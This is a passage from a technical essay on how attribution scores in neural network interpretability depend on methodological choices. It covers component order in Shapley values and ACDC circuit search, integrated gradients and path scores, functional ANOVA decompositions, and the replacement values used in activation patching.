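Sometimes a researcher has a reason to prefer certain orders. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) proposed choosing orders based on known causal relationships. Their scores are random-order values for a model's input features, with two ways to assign probabilities to the orders. One allows only orders in which known causes precede their effects, which favours explanations in terms of root causes. The other puts effects before their causes, which favours explanations in terms of immediate causes. If no causal relationships are known, both reduce to ordinary Shapley values.

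Their main example is a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They averaged each feature's contribution over the orders in which age, sex, native country and race come before the eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest score in this causes-first average, accounting for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Their value function averages over the values that missing features tend to take given the known ones, so a feature that comes early also receives credit for what it predicts about later features. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the causes-first orders give sex the credit for that shared information.

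This order is well suited to measuring how much sex predicts before anything else about a person is known, but not how much it adds once occupation and working hours are known. To test for unfair discrimination, Frye and colleagues use a variant of the effects-first approach. Causal knowledge therefore narrows the choice of orders but doesn't determine which of these two questions to ask.

Every sharing system satisfies the Shapley axioms other than symmetry, so the claim that only random-order values do is too strong. Singling out random-order values requires a further condition, such as Dehez's rule against negative scores.

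In a neural network, the causal order is known exactly because each layer computes from the layers before it. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, could express this order because it computes asymmetric Shapley values from a partial causal ordering, in which several features can share a position. For a transformer, the heads of one layer would share a position, and the positions would follow the order of the layers.

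But the meaning of layer order depends on what happens to the heads outside S. Suppose that an early head E affects the output only through a later head L, and that together they raise the logit difference from 0 to 3. The table gives the scores under three possible definitions of v.

| Heads in S | Heads outside S | v(E) | v(L) | Scores if E comes first | Scores if L comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
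| Get their stored clean activations | Stay corrupted | 0 | 3 | E 0, L 3 | E 0, L 3 |
| Get their stored clean activations | Recompute from what reaches them | 3 | 3 | E 3, L 0 | E 0, L 3 |
| Compute from what reaches them | Stay corrupted | 0 | 0 | E 0, L 3 | E 3, L 0 |

If heads outside S recompute, as in ordinary denoising, restoring E first also changes L's output, and E gets all the credit. If heads outside S stay corrupted, restoring E first has no effect because L's output doesn't change, and L gets the credit. Restoring the layers from first to last can therefore give the credit to either head in a chain. A researcher who reports scores from layer order needs to specify the order and whether heads outside S recompute.

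### Searches that prune one connection at a time

Order also matters when researchers use patching to find a circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used search called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. Working back from the output towards the input, ACDC replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from the corrupted run and measures how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model. If the increase is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. ACDC therefore measures each edge's effect in a model where the edges it pruned earlier are still corrupted.

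For the three heads above, changing only the order in which a search tests them can change which heads it keeps. Suppose the search removes any head whose removal lowers v by less than 1.5. In the order A, B, C, it removes A, which leaves the output unchanged, and keeps B and C, which together preserve the full output of 5. In the order B, C, A, it keeps B, removes C and keeps A, for an output of 4. In the order C, B, A, it removes C and then B, each of which lowers the output by 1, and keeps only A, for an output of 3.

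Conmy and colleagues tested the ACDC algorithm on a toy transformer where either of two heads is enough to produce the output, and found that it pruned whichever head it tested first and kept the other. The user chooses the order in which the algorithm visits an edge's possible sources. In one of their experiments, on a two-layer model that completes repeated sequences, visiting heads in increasing order of index was important for better results. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the visiting order significantly affects ACDC's performance.

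Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary labels, so ideally they would not affect which circuit ACDC finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using the indirect object identification task in GPT-2. They kept the threshold fixed and changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. When they replaced pruned signals with signals from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and only 174 of the 608 edges found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. With zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 of the 6,951 edges found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

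These figures are strong evidence that ACDC depends on the order, but the ratio of shared edges to the union exaggerates how much two typical runs disagree, because each additional run can only shrink the set of shared edges and enlarge the union. About half of the edges in an average circuit appeared under every ordering with corrupted prompts, compared with only about a seventh with zeros.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows order dependence in the full model. They identified three edges that form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. The full model chose the correct name on 100% of prompts. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or 99.9%, removing any two reduced it to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and removing all three reduced it to 31.2%. If a researcher removes the edges one after another, the second edge removed therefore accounts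 for about 68 of the 68.8 points lost, whichever edge it is. Averaging each edge's score over the six possible orders gives about 23 points per edge.

Removing any one of these edges alone changes accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so all three would look negligible on that test. This pattern may come partly from using accuracy as the measure, because accuracy stays at 100% until the logit difference changes sign. The first removal might have lowered the logit difference considerably without changing many answers.

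### Changing all the inputs gradually

Cumulative patching switches each component from corrupted to clean in one step. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, moves all the inputs together in very small steps. It starts at a baseline x′, which stands for absence, and follows the straight line to the actual input x. At each point it uses the gradient, the rate at which the output f changes with each input. The score of input i is

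(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

The scores are complete for essentially the same reason as before: the small changes along the line add up to the total change. Within one tiny step, the interaction between inputs is negligible, so the gradient divides the step's effect among them unambiguously. But an input's contribution to a step depends on how far the other inputs have already moved, which depends on the route.

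For example, the field in the first section grows from 2 to 4 in length and from 3 to 5 in width. Its area is length times width, so the credit for the change in length is the added length times the width when the length changes.

| Route | Credit to length | Credit to width |
|---|---|---|
| Length grows first, then width | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Both grow at steady rates | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
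| Width grows first, then length | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

When both sides grow steadily, the width averages 4 while the length is growing, and the length averages 3 while the width is growing. Restoring components one at a time corresponds to a route with right-angled turns, as in the first and last rows. Curved routes give the values in between. If the width grows slowly at first and faster later, following 3 + 2α² while the length follows 2 + 2α, the length is credited with about 7.3 and the width with about 6.7. The straight line has the advantage of treating the inputs alike, but it is straight only on a particular scale. If both sides grew at constant percentage rates, the credits would be about 8.06 for the length and 5.94 for the width.

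When the sides grow steadily, each gets the average of its credits under the two orders, which is its Shapley value. This agreement holds for any multilinear function, meaning one that, like a product, is linear in each input while the others are fixed. Most neural networks are not multilinear.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ for the overlapping heads if the later component adds their signals of 3 and 2 and caps the sum at 3. Suppose both signals rise together from zero to full strength. Their sum reaches the cap 60% of the way along, when A has contributed 1.8 and B 1.2. Further increases don't change the output, so these are the integrated gradients scores, whereas the Shapley values are 2 and 1. The integrated gradients scores happen to match division in proportion to the restore-one effects. All four entries of v are the same as before, so the difference comes from the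 output at intermediate signal strengths, which ordinary patching does not measure.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) extends integrated gradients to paths through a network, which are chains of connected units from input to output. By the chain rule, the output's gradient with respect to an input is a sum over the paths that start at that input. Each term is the product of the derivatives along one path, and integrating it along the line from the baseline to the actual input gives that path's score. The path scores add up to the total change in the output. A unit's score is the sum of the scores of the paths through it, and an input's score is its usual integrated gradient.

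One benefit of using the straight line is that scores do not depend on how finely a researcher divides a component. In the AND pair, splitting head A into halves raised its Shapley value from 1.5 to 2. If the later component multiplies the signals from the two halves and from B, each signal gets a score of 1 along the straight line, so A gets 2 whether or not it is split. Straight-line scores can therefore match Shapley values for the halves of a head but not for the whole head.

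Liu and colleagues compare their scores with patching on a toy network that computes d = a + b − ab from a baseline of zero. Each input has a direct path to the output and a path through a hidden unit c, which handles the product. To patch the paths separately, they give each path its own copy of the input.

| Path | Keep only this path | Remove only this path | Path score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
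| a → d | a | a | a | a |
| b → d | b | b | b | b |
| a → c → d | 0 | −ab | −ab/2 | −ab/2 |
| b → c → d | 0 | −ab | −ab/2 | −ab/2 |
| Sum | a + b | a + b − 2ab | a + b − ab | a + b − ab |

Keeping one path at a time never counts the product, which needs both paths through c. Removing one path at a time counts it twice, because losing either path eliminates it. When a = b = 1, the output is 1, but the keep-one effects sum to 2 and the remove-one effects sum to 0. The path scores match the Shapley values because the output, a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂, is multilinear in the four copies. Liu and colleagues state that this match is not guaranteed in general, and the ceiling example shows how it can fail.

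They also tested the method on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For the 100 strongest paths through one unit, they measured the patching effect in 3,001 contexts, each with a different set of the layer's other units at their baseline values. The path scores stayed close to the patching effects, and the gap was much smaller than many of the differences between contexts. This is good evidence that the scores are a reasonable summary of patching effects in that network, but the comparison would still need to be made in a large language model. Liu and colleagues argue that small steps also avoid the large replacements that can push a network outside its normal range. This argument is only partly convincing because, with a black image as the baseline, most of the line consists of dimmed digits, which the network may not have encountered in training.

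## What does functional ANOVA fix, and what does it leave to choice?

Cumulative patching, Shapley values and path scores all end with one number per component, so they must spread every interaction over its members. Functional ANOVA keeps the interactions as separate terms. It writes a function of several inputs as a constant, an effect of each input alone, an effect of each pair, and so on up to one term for all the inputs together. For two inputs,

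f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

Functional ANOVA takes its name from the analysis of variance, the technique whose use in genetics Lewontin criticised. The inputs are usually features of the data, such as a person's age, but they can also be masks on a network's components. A component keeps its clean activation if its mask is 1, and a researcher replaces that activation if the mask is 0. The function f is then the value function v.

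### Moving effects without changing the function

The equation alone does not determine its terms. Anyone can add a function of x₁ to f₁ and subtract it from f₁₂, and the sum stays the same. For example,

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1.

The left side has two single effects and an interaction. The right side has an interaction and a constant, and no single effects at all. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, call this a problem of identifiability. They point out that for any numbers α and β,

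x₁x₂ = (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β) + βx₁ + αx₂ − αβ,

so a researcher can make the single effects larger or smaller at will. Requiring every term to average zero overall is not enough to prevent this. If the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the interaction term averages zero whenever αβ = −ρ, and infinitely many pairs of α and β satisfy that.

Their remedy, purification, leaves in the interaction only what the single effects cannot express. Take an AND gate on two masks, z₁z₂, and suppose that all four combinations of masks are equally likely. As a pure interaction, the gate is a table with 0 and 0 in the row for z₁ = 0, and 0 and 1 in the row for z₁ = 1. Purification subtracts each row's mean (0 and 0.5) from that row and adds it to the effect of z₁. It then moves the column means (−0.25 and 0.25) to the effect of z₂, and finally moves the mean of each single effect to the constant.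 The result is

z₁z₂ = 0.25 + 0.5(z₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(z₂ − 0.5) + (z₁ − 0.5)(z₂ − 0.5).

If the inputs are correlated, correcting the columns can disturb the rows. The algorithm then repeats the steps, and Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount left to move at least halves each time. When all four input combinations are equally likely, an OR gate has a constant of 0.75, the same single effects as the AND gate, and the same interaction with the opposite sign. Patching researchers distinguish these two patterns, but their interactions are equally strong in this case.

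Purification considerably changed the interpretation of models fitted to real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models with interactions to imitate COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Before purification, many of the single effects in boosted decision trees had the opposite sign from those in other additive models of the same data. After purification, trees with pairwise interactions agreed with the other models much better. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified interaction of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this effect, which Lengerich and colleagues traced to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. Purification never changes a model's predictions, so testing accuracy could not have revealed that the unpurified effects were misleading.

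In the same paper, Lengerich and colleagues reinterpret an earlier study that used five kinds of simulated joint effect to test whether random forests can detect interactions between genetic variants, and reached a pessimistic conclusion. After purification, four of the five have interactions of the same size, 0.25, but the single effects in the "synergistic" data are three times those in the "interaction only" data. They conclude that, among equally strong interactions, the forests favored those whose variables also had strong single effects.

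### One formula, many decompositions

Purification needs a weight for each combination of inputs, and the result depends on the weights. In the COMPAS models, the strength of the single effects varied significantly with the assumed distribution of defendants. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the risk curve for one blood test changed shape in places with different weights, although the curve for age barely changed.

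Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, show how wide the choice is. Their formula needs one operation Pⱼ for each input, which turns f into a function that does not depend on xⱼ. Each Pⱼ must be a projection, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The projections must also commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Any such set of projections gives a decomposition. To get the term for a set S, apply Pⱼ for every input outside S and I − Pⱼ for every input inside S, where I leaves the function as it is. For two inputs, the terms are

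f₀ = P₁P₂f, f₁ = (I − P₁)P₂f, f₂ = P₁(I − P₂)f, f₁₂ = (I − P₁)(I − P₂)f.

The terms add up to f because Pⱼ + (I − Pⱼ) = I for each input j, and expanding the product of these sums gives one term for every set of inputs. An equivalent recursive definition of the term for S takes f with the inputs outside S removed and subtracts the terms for all the smaller sets inside S.

In the averaged version, which is the classical functional ANOVA, Pⱼ averages f over the values of xⱼ. In the anchored version, Pⱼ sets xⱼ to one fixed value. Gao and Hesthaven (2010), in *On ANOVA expansions and strategies for choosing the anchor point*, compare the two as ways of approximating a function with only its low-order terms. The anchored version requires much less computation because it needs no averages, but its accuracy "depends sensitively" on the anchor, and they know of no rigorous rule for choosing the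 best one for a general function. They find that a random anchor generally gives a poor approximation and recommend the centre of a grid used for numerical integration. This advice is sensible for approximation but cannot identify a correct interaction, because the full set of terms reproduces f exactly for every anchor.

For independent inputs, the averaged version is the only one in which every term averages to zero over any one of its inputs, whatever values the others take. Under this condition, averaging the two-input equation over both inputs leaves only f₀, so f₀ must be the mean of f. Averaging over x₂ alone leaves f₀ + f₁(x₁), which determines f₁. Averaging over x₁ alone determines f₂ in the same way, and f₁₂ is whatever remains.

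The zero-mean condition also makes the terms orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. This is because at least one input appears in only one of the two terms, and averaging over that input makes the product zero. The variances of the terms therefore add up to the variance of f, so a researcher can report what percentage of it comes from interactions.

### An AND gate under different mask distributions

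These conditions determine the terms for a given distribution, but the researcher still has to choose the distribution. Suppose each mask of the AND gate is on with probability p, independently of the other. The terms are

f₀ = p², f₁ = p(z₁ − p), f₂ = p(z₂ − p), f₁₂ = (z₁ − p)(z₂ − p).

The table gives their values at the point where both masks are on and the gate outputs 1.

| p | Constant | Each single effect | Interaction | Interaction's share of variance |
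|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none to divide |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to divide |

At p = 0, the comparison is with the fully corrupted run, and the interaction term supplies the whole output. At p = 0.9, it supplies only 0.01. The gate is the same in every row, and the contrast f₁₂(1, 1) − f₁₂(1, 0) − f₁₂(0, 1) + f₁₂(0, 0) equals 1 for every p. The choice of distribution affects how far the point with both masks on lies from the average, and therefore how much of the output the interaction term supplies there.

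The last column is (1 − p)/(1 + p), so an AND gate looks almost additive when most masks are on. This may help explain why a linear model predicted Shah and colleagues' ablations well, since they left 90 or 95 percent of the components on. A linear model can predict well near the clean run even if components interact strongly further away.

Lengerich and colleagues recommend using the true distribution of the data. This works for features such as age, which have a distribution in the world. Masks have no such distribution to draw on, because every component is on in ordinary use. That corresponds to p = 1, where the decomposition of the clean output is a constant and there is no variation to explain. A researcher who decomposes an output over masks therefore has to choose a distribution of interventions and say why it suits the question.

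The choice also affects scores from a fixed sharing rule. The overlapping heads correspond to f = 3z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₁z₂. With both heads clean, splitting the interaction equally gives A a score of (1 − p)(2 − p) and B a score of (1 − p)². The scores are the familiar 2 and 1 at p = 0, 0.75 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, and 0.11 and 0.01 at p = 0.9. The ratio of A's score to B's rises from 2 to 3 to 11, although the researcher splits the interaction equally each time.

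### The same terms as dividends

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the terms of functional ANOVA, evaluated at a point x, are the Harsanyi dividends of a cooperative game. In this game, v(S) is the value of f at x after removing the inputs outside S. For the AND gate with both masks on, v(none) = p², v(A) = v(B) = p and v(A and B) = 1. The single dividends are therefore p − p² and the joint dividend is 1 − 2p + p², as in the table above.

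Functional ANOVA is therefore unique in the same sense as dividends are, and it also leaves open how to divide each interaction among its components. Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this remaining choice with a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" has a negative individual effect. Its Shapley value is positive because it interacts positively with other words, particularly "bad" and "enjoyable".

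They distinguish three ways to remove an input, which differ in how much they use the distribution of the data:

- **Baseline:** set the removed inputs to fixed values b. This is the anchored version.
- **Marginal:** average over the removed inputs' own joint distribution, ignoring the values of the inputs that remain.
- **Conditional:** average over the values that the removed inputs tend to take given the inputs that remain.

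If the inputs are independent, the marginal and conditional versions are the same. If f is also multilinear and b is the mean of the inputs, the baseline version matches them. If f is linear, the marginal version matches the baseline version with b at the mean, even when the inputs are correlated.

The versions agree for the multilinear formula that fills in between the measured on/off states, but not necessarily for the network itself at intermediate activations. A mask's mean is p, so if p is 0.5, the mean corresponds to an activation halfway between its clean and replaced values. With both masks at 0.5, the formula z₁z₂ gives 0.25, but a real network could give something quite different.

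### Inputs that depend on each other

Researchers can set masks independently, but activations are usually correlated, because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input. The three versions then differ, and the conditional version can create interactions that the function does not have. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The expected value of x₂ given x₁ is 0.5x₁, and the reverse also holds, so the conditional single effects are 1.5x₁ and 1.5x₂. These add up to 1.5f, so the interaction term has to be −0.5(x₁ + x₂) to bring the sum back to f.

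In an experiment by Fumagalli and colleagues, a fitted model with four inputs did not depend on the fourth. When they raised the correlation between the inputs to 0.9, the fourth input's conditional single effect became as large as those of the others. The baseline version did not change. The marginal version's weakness is that it combines inputs as if they were unrelated, so it can evaluate the model on combinations that rarely or never occur.

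In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a generalisation that avoids these spurious interactions. He looks for the terms whose sum comes closest to f under the distribution of the data, subject to hierarchical orthogonality. This condition requires each term to have a zero average product with every function of a strictly smaller group of its own inputs. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Stone in 1994. Under this condition, the interaction f₁₂ must average zero given x₁, and also given x₂, so it contains nothing either input could supply alone. The single effects f₁ and f₂ may still be correlated, so the variances of the terms no longer have to add up to the variance of f.

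For f = x₁ + x₂, Hooker's interaction is zero, as it should be. The results differ more for x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the model Il Idrissi and colleagues use in *Beyond Shapley Values*. The table shows this model's terms at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where f = 5, with the same distribution as before. The Shapley values split the interaction equally.

| Version | Constant | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Interaction | Shapley values |
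|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 and 1.75 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.75 and 0.75 |
| Hooker | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.35 and 1.15 |

Each row's terms add up to 5, yet the interaction ranges from −1.5 to 2.5. With uncorrelated inputs, every row would match the first. Hooker's interaction is small because much of x₁x₂ is predictable from one input. Given x₁, the product averages 0.5x₁², so Hooker's condition adds 0.4(x₁² − 1) to the effect of x₁ and a matching term to the effect of x₂. Hooker's decomposition describes well what each input contributes across this population, but someone who wants to read the model's formula would prefer the first row, where the interaction is exactly x₁x₂. *Beyond Shapley Values* attributes the scores of 3 and 2 to a correction for correlation. Those scores equal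 the baseline scores, and they do not satisfy Hooker's condition, because x₁x₂ averages 0.5 rather than zero.

The correction uses oblique projections, which *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) develops in full. A conditional average is an orthogonal projection: it gives the best prediction of f from the inputs in S, using any information they carry about the other inputs. An oblique projection onto functions of the inputs in S keeps the terms for subsets of S and drops all others, even those correlated with the terms it keeps. The interactions then follow from the usual alternating sum, with oblique projections in place of conditional averages.

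Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023) prove that this decomposition exists and is unique under two conditions. First, no group of inputs may determine another unless one contains the other. Second, the dependence between groups must not be so strong that their effects cannot be separated. An earlier proof in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) follows Stone's argument. Il Idrissi and colleagues also note that uniqueness depends on the choice to make each term orthogonal to the terms for all smaller sets of inputs within its own. A different requirement could lead to a different decomposition.

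Two results from 2026 make Hooker's terms explicit. For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues assume that the inputs lie in a bounded box and that their joint density stays between two positive limits. They build a family of functions from polynomials divided by the density of the inputs involved, and prove that every f has exactly one stable expansion in it, so computing the decomposition means estimating the expansion's coefficients. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) covers categorical inputs, including on/off masks, and obtains the terms by solving linear equations. A decomposition always exists in this case, and it is unique if every combination of categories has positive probability.

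If some combinations never occur, the decomposition may not be unique. In one of their examples, two on/off inputs are never both on. A constant and two single effects can then fit the three remaining combinations exactly, whatever their values, without an interaction. A researcher who runs the corrupted prompt and then restores each of two heads separately gets this kind of data. The overlapping, additive and AND pairs would all look additive, because only the run with both heads clean can distinguish them.

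Their algorithm breaks such ties in favor of smaller sets and, among sets of equal size, whichever comes first in a list. In one test, the function was the sign of X₁ − X₂ + 0.5X₃, where X₃ always equaled X₂. The decomposition contained effects of X₁ and X₂ but none of X₃, although X₃ appears in the formula. ACDC has the same difficulty, because which of two redundant heads survives depends on the order of the search.

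The preference for small sets works well on some data and badly on others. The effects of single features reproduced a mushroom classifier almost perfectly on the 8,124 mushrooms in its dataset, though these cover a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁴ possible feature combinations. Such effects explained 45% of the variance for a Connect-4 model and 0.3% for a model that classifies poker hands, where a card's value depends on the other cards.

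### What no choice of projections can change

Kuo and colleagues also prove that their decompositions are minimal. If f can be written as a sum in which no term depends on all the inputs in some set Z, then for every choice of projections, the decomposition's term for Z is zero, and so is its term for every larger set that contains Z. This is because I − Pⱼ gives zero when applied to a function that does not depend on xⱼ. The formula for the Z term applies I − Pⱼ for every input in Z, and each term in the original sum is independent of at least one of those inputs, so each becomes zero.

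If the function has no interaction between some components, the decomposition therefore shows none, whatever the anchor or averaging weights. For example, if two heads contribute additively in every state of the other components, no choice of p can make them appear to interact. With dependent inputs, the marginal version and Hooker's keep this property, but the conditional version produces an interaction even for x₁ + x₂, which is a strong reason not to use it to test for interactions.

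The converse is weaker. If f cannot be written as a sum without a term that depends on all of Z, every decomposition has a non-zero term for Z or for a larger set containing it, but the choice of projections can determine which. Consider the three backup heads, any one of which is enough to raise the logit difference from 0 to 3. With the fully corrupted run as the anchor, each pair has an interaction of −3. With the clean run as the anchor, the pair terms are zero everywhere, because corrupting two heads has no effect while the third is clean, and the only interaction is among all three heads. Heads A and B therefore interact under both anchors if an interaction can involve other heads, but they have a pairwise interaction only under the corrupted anchor.

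The guarantee also applies only to one measure of the output, because heads that are additive in logits can still interact in probabilities.

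## How does the replacement value change a component's score?

A distribution over masks determines how often researchers replace each component, but they must also choose what to put in its place. Later layers always receive some vector in place of the component's output, even if it is all zeros, so changing the replacement changes v and can change every score.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare five common kinds of replacement, the last of which is their own proposal.

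| Replacement | What goes in the component's place | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The effect of the component writing anything at all |
| Mean | Its average activation over a set of reference prompts | The effect of its departure from that average |
| Resample | Its activation on another prompt, drawn at random | The effect of its output fitting this prompt and not a random one |
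| Counterfactual prompt | Its activation on a matched prompt with certain words changed | The effect of its response to those words |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss on the task | The effect of losing what it conveys about the prompt, given the least harmful constant |

In functional ANOVA, a fixed replacement gives the baseline version of the decomposition, and averaging over resampled prompts gives the marginal version. Four of the five replacements do not depend on the current prompt, so they carry no information about it. The exception is the replacement taken from a counterfactual prompt, which usually shares most of its words with the current prompt.

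### A product under three baselines

Suppose a model's output is x₁x₂ and its two components have clean values of 2 and 3, so the clean output is 6. The table gives the results for three pairs of replacement values.

| Baseline | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | Single effects | Interaction | Total effect | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
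| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 and 3 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 2 | 12 | −2 and 8 | −4 | 2 | −4 and 6 |

The three rows use the same model and clean values but different baselines. The total effect is the clean output minus the output at the baseline, so each row divides a different total. The first component gets half of the total in the first row but a negative score in the last, where restoring its clean value lowers it from 4 to 2.

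For a baseline of (b₁, b₂), the single effects are (x₁ − b₁)b₂ and (x₂ − b₂)b₁, and the interaction is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). The Shapley value of the first component is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂)/2, so it also depends on the second component's replacement value. If b₁ stays at 1 and b₂ rises from 1 to 5, the first component's score doubles from 2 to 4.

The interaction here is the distance between one component's clean and replacement values, multiplied by the corresponding distance for the other component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a similar formula for transformers, in which the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it depends on how far the change of prompt moves each of them and on the average curvature of the later layers between those states. They checked this on six attention heads from the IOI task by gradually moving each head's activation from its clean value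 to its value on the corrupted prompt. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, so its size depends partly on how different the researcher's chosen prompt is from the clean one.

Mean and resample replacement can also disagree in the product example. Suppose that half of the other prompts give activations of (0, 0) and half give (2, 2). Mean replacement uses (1, 1) and gives scores of 2 and 3. Resample replacement takes both activations from the same random prompt, which raises the average v(none) from 1 to 2 because the two activations are high together. This lowers the total effect to 4 and the average scores to 1.5 and 2.5. The remove-one effects are 3 and 4 under both methods, so a researcher who only corrupts one component at a time would not notice the difference.

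### Experiments that change only the replacement

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of making the corrupted run, which supplies the value of every component that isn't restored. One adds random noise to the vectors that represent the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda tested both on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the clean activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of where the model recalls facts. The peak was much weaker with swapped words. Across different numbers of restored layers, it was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

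Their IOI experiments are good evidence for one possible reason, which is that noise damages more than the information the task needs. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads directed 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a word swap they did the same with the names' roles exchanged, but after noise they divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads then recovered the whole logit difference in the swapped run but only about half of it in the noisy run. Noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak, however. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping words gave the sharper result.

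The results also depended on which words were changed. Corrupting only the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three Name Mover Heads, while corrupting the other two names in the sentence revealed all of them with almost every technique.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied the faithfulness of whole circuits, which is the percentage of the model's logit difference that remains when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% for the IOI circuit, using mean activations from prompts with three unrelated names as replacements. Miller and colleagues found systematically lower scores when they used activations from individual prompts of this kind. The difference was statistically significant when they replaced the outputs of whole heads, but not when they replaced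 single connections. When they used mean activations, averaging over more prompts gave higher faithfulness.

They also examined a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a program called Tracr compiled it from code. At each position in a text, the model computes what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. The model uses one connection only to get each character's position. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt preserves this information, and the circuit can leave the connection out. Zeros destroy the information, so the circuit for zero replacement must include the connection. Three automatic search methods that used other prompts' activations had seemed to make mistakes on this model because earlier researchers judged them against the circuit for zeros. All three were perfect when judged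 against the circuit for prompt replacement. This is stronger evidence than the IOI scores, because an incomplete understanding of the model cannot explain the disagreement.

Zero replacement tends to require larger circuits in trained models too. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero replacement was "too aggressive" and that more components had to stay in the circuit to preserve performance. The ACDC searches by Chen and colleagues found circuits with six times as many edges when using zeros as when using corrupted prompts.

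### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson explain such gaps by separating two ways a replacement can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing inserts information that is wrong or conflicts with what the other components convey. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information disappeared, a well-calibrated model would give each label a probability of one half. If a researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one. The second result is much worse, and the extra harm comes from the inserted activation rather than the loss of the component's information.

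Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. It replaces a component's output with a constant, found by gradient descent, that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones on average over the task. No other prompt-independent replacement can do less damage, because the average loss over random values is never below the loss at the best single value. Any extra damage from zeros, means or resampling is therefore due to spoofing.

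Li and Janson measured the damage on IOI from replacing each of the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities move from those of the full model.

| Replacement | Mean loss per component | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
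| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, a different replacement value would have avoided about nine tenths of the damage caused by replacing its output with zeros. The methods also rank components differently, so rescaling the scores would not make them agree.

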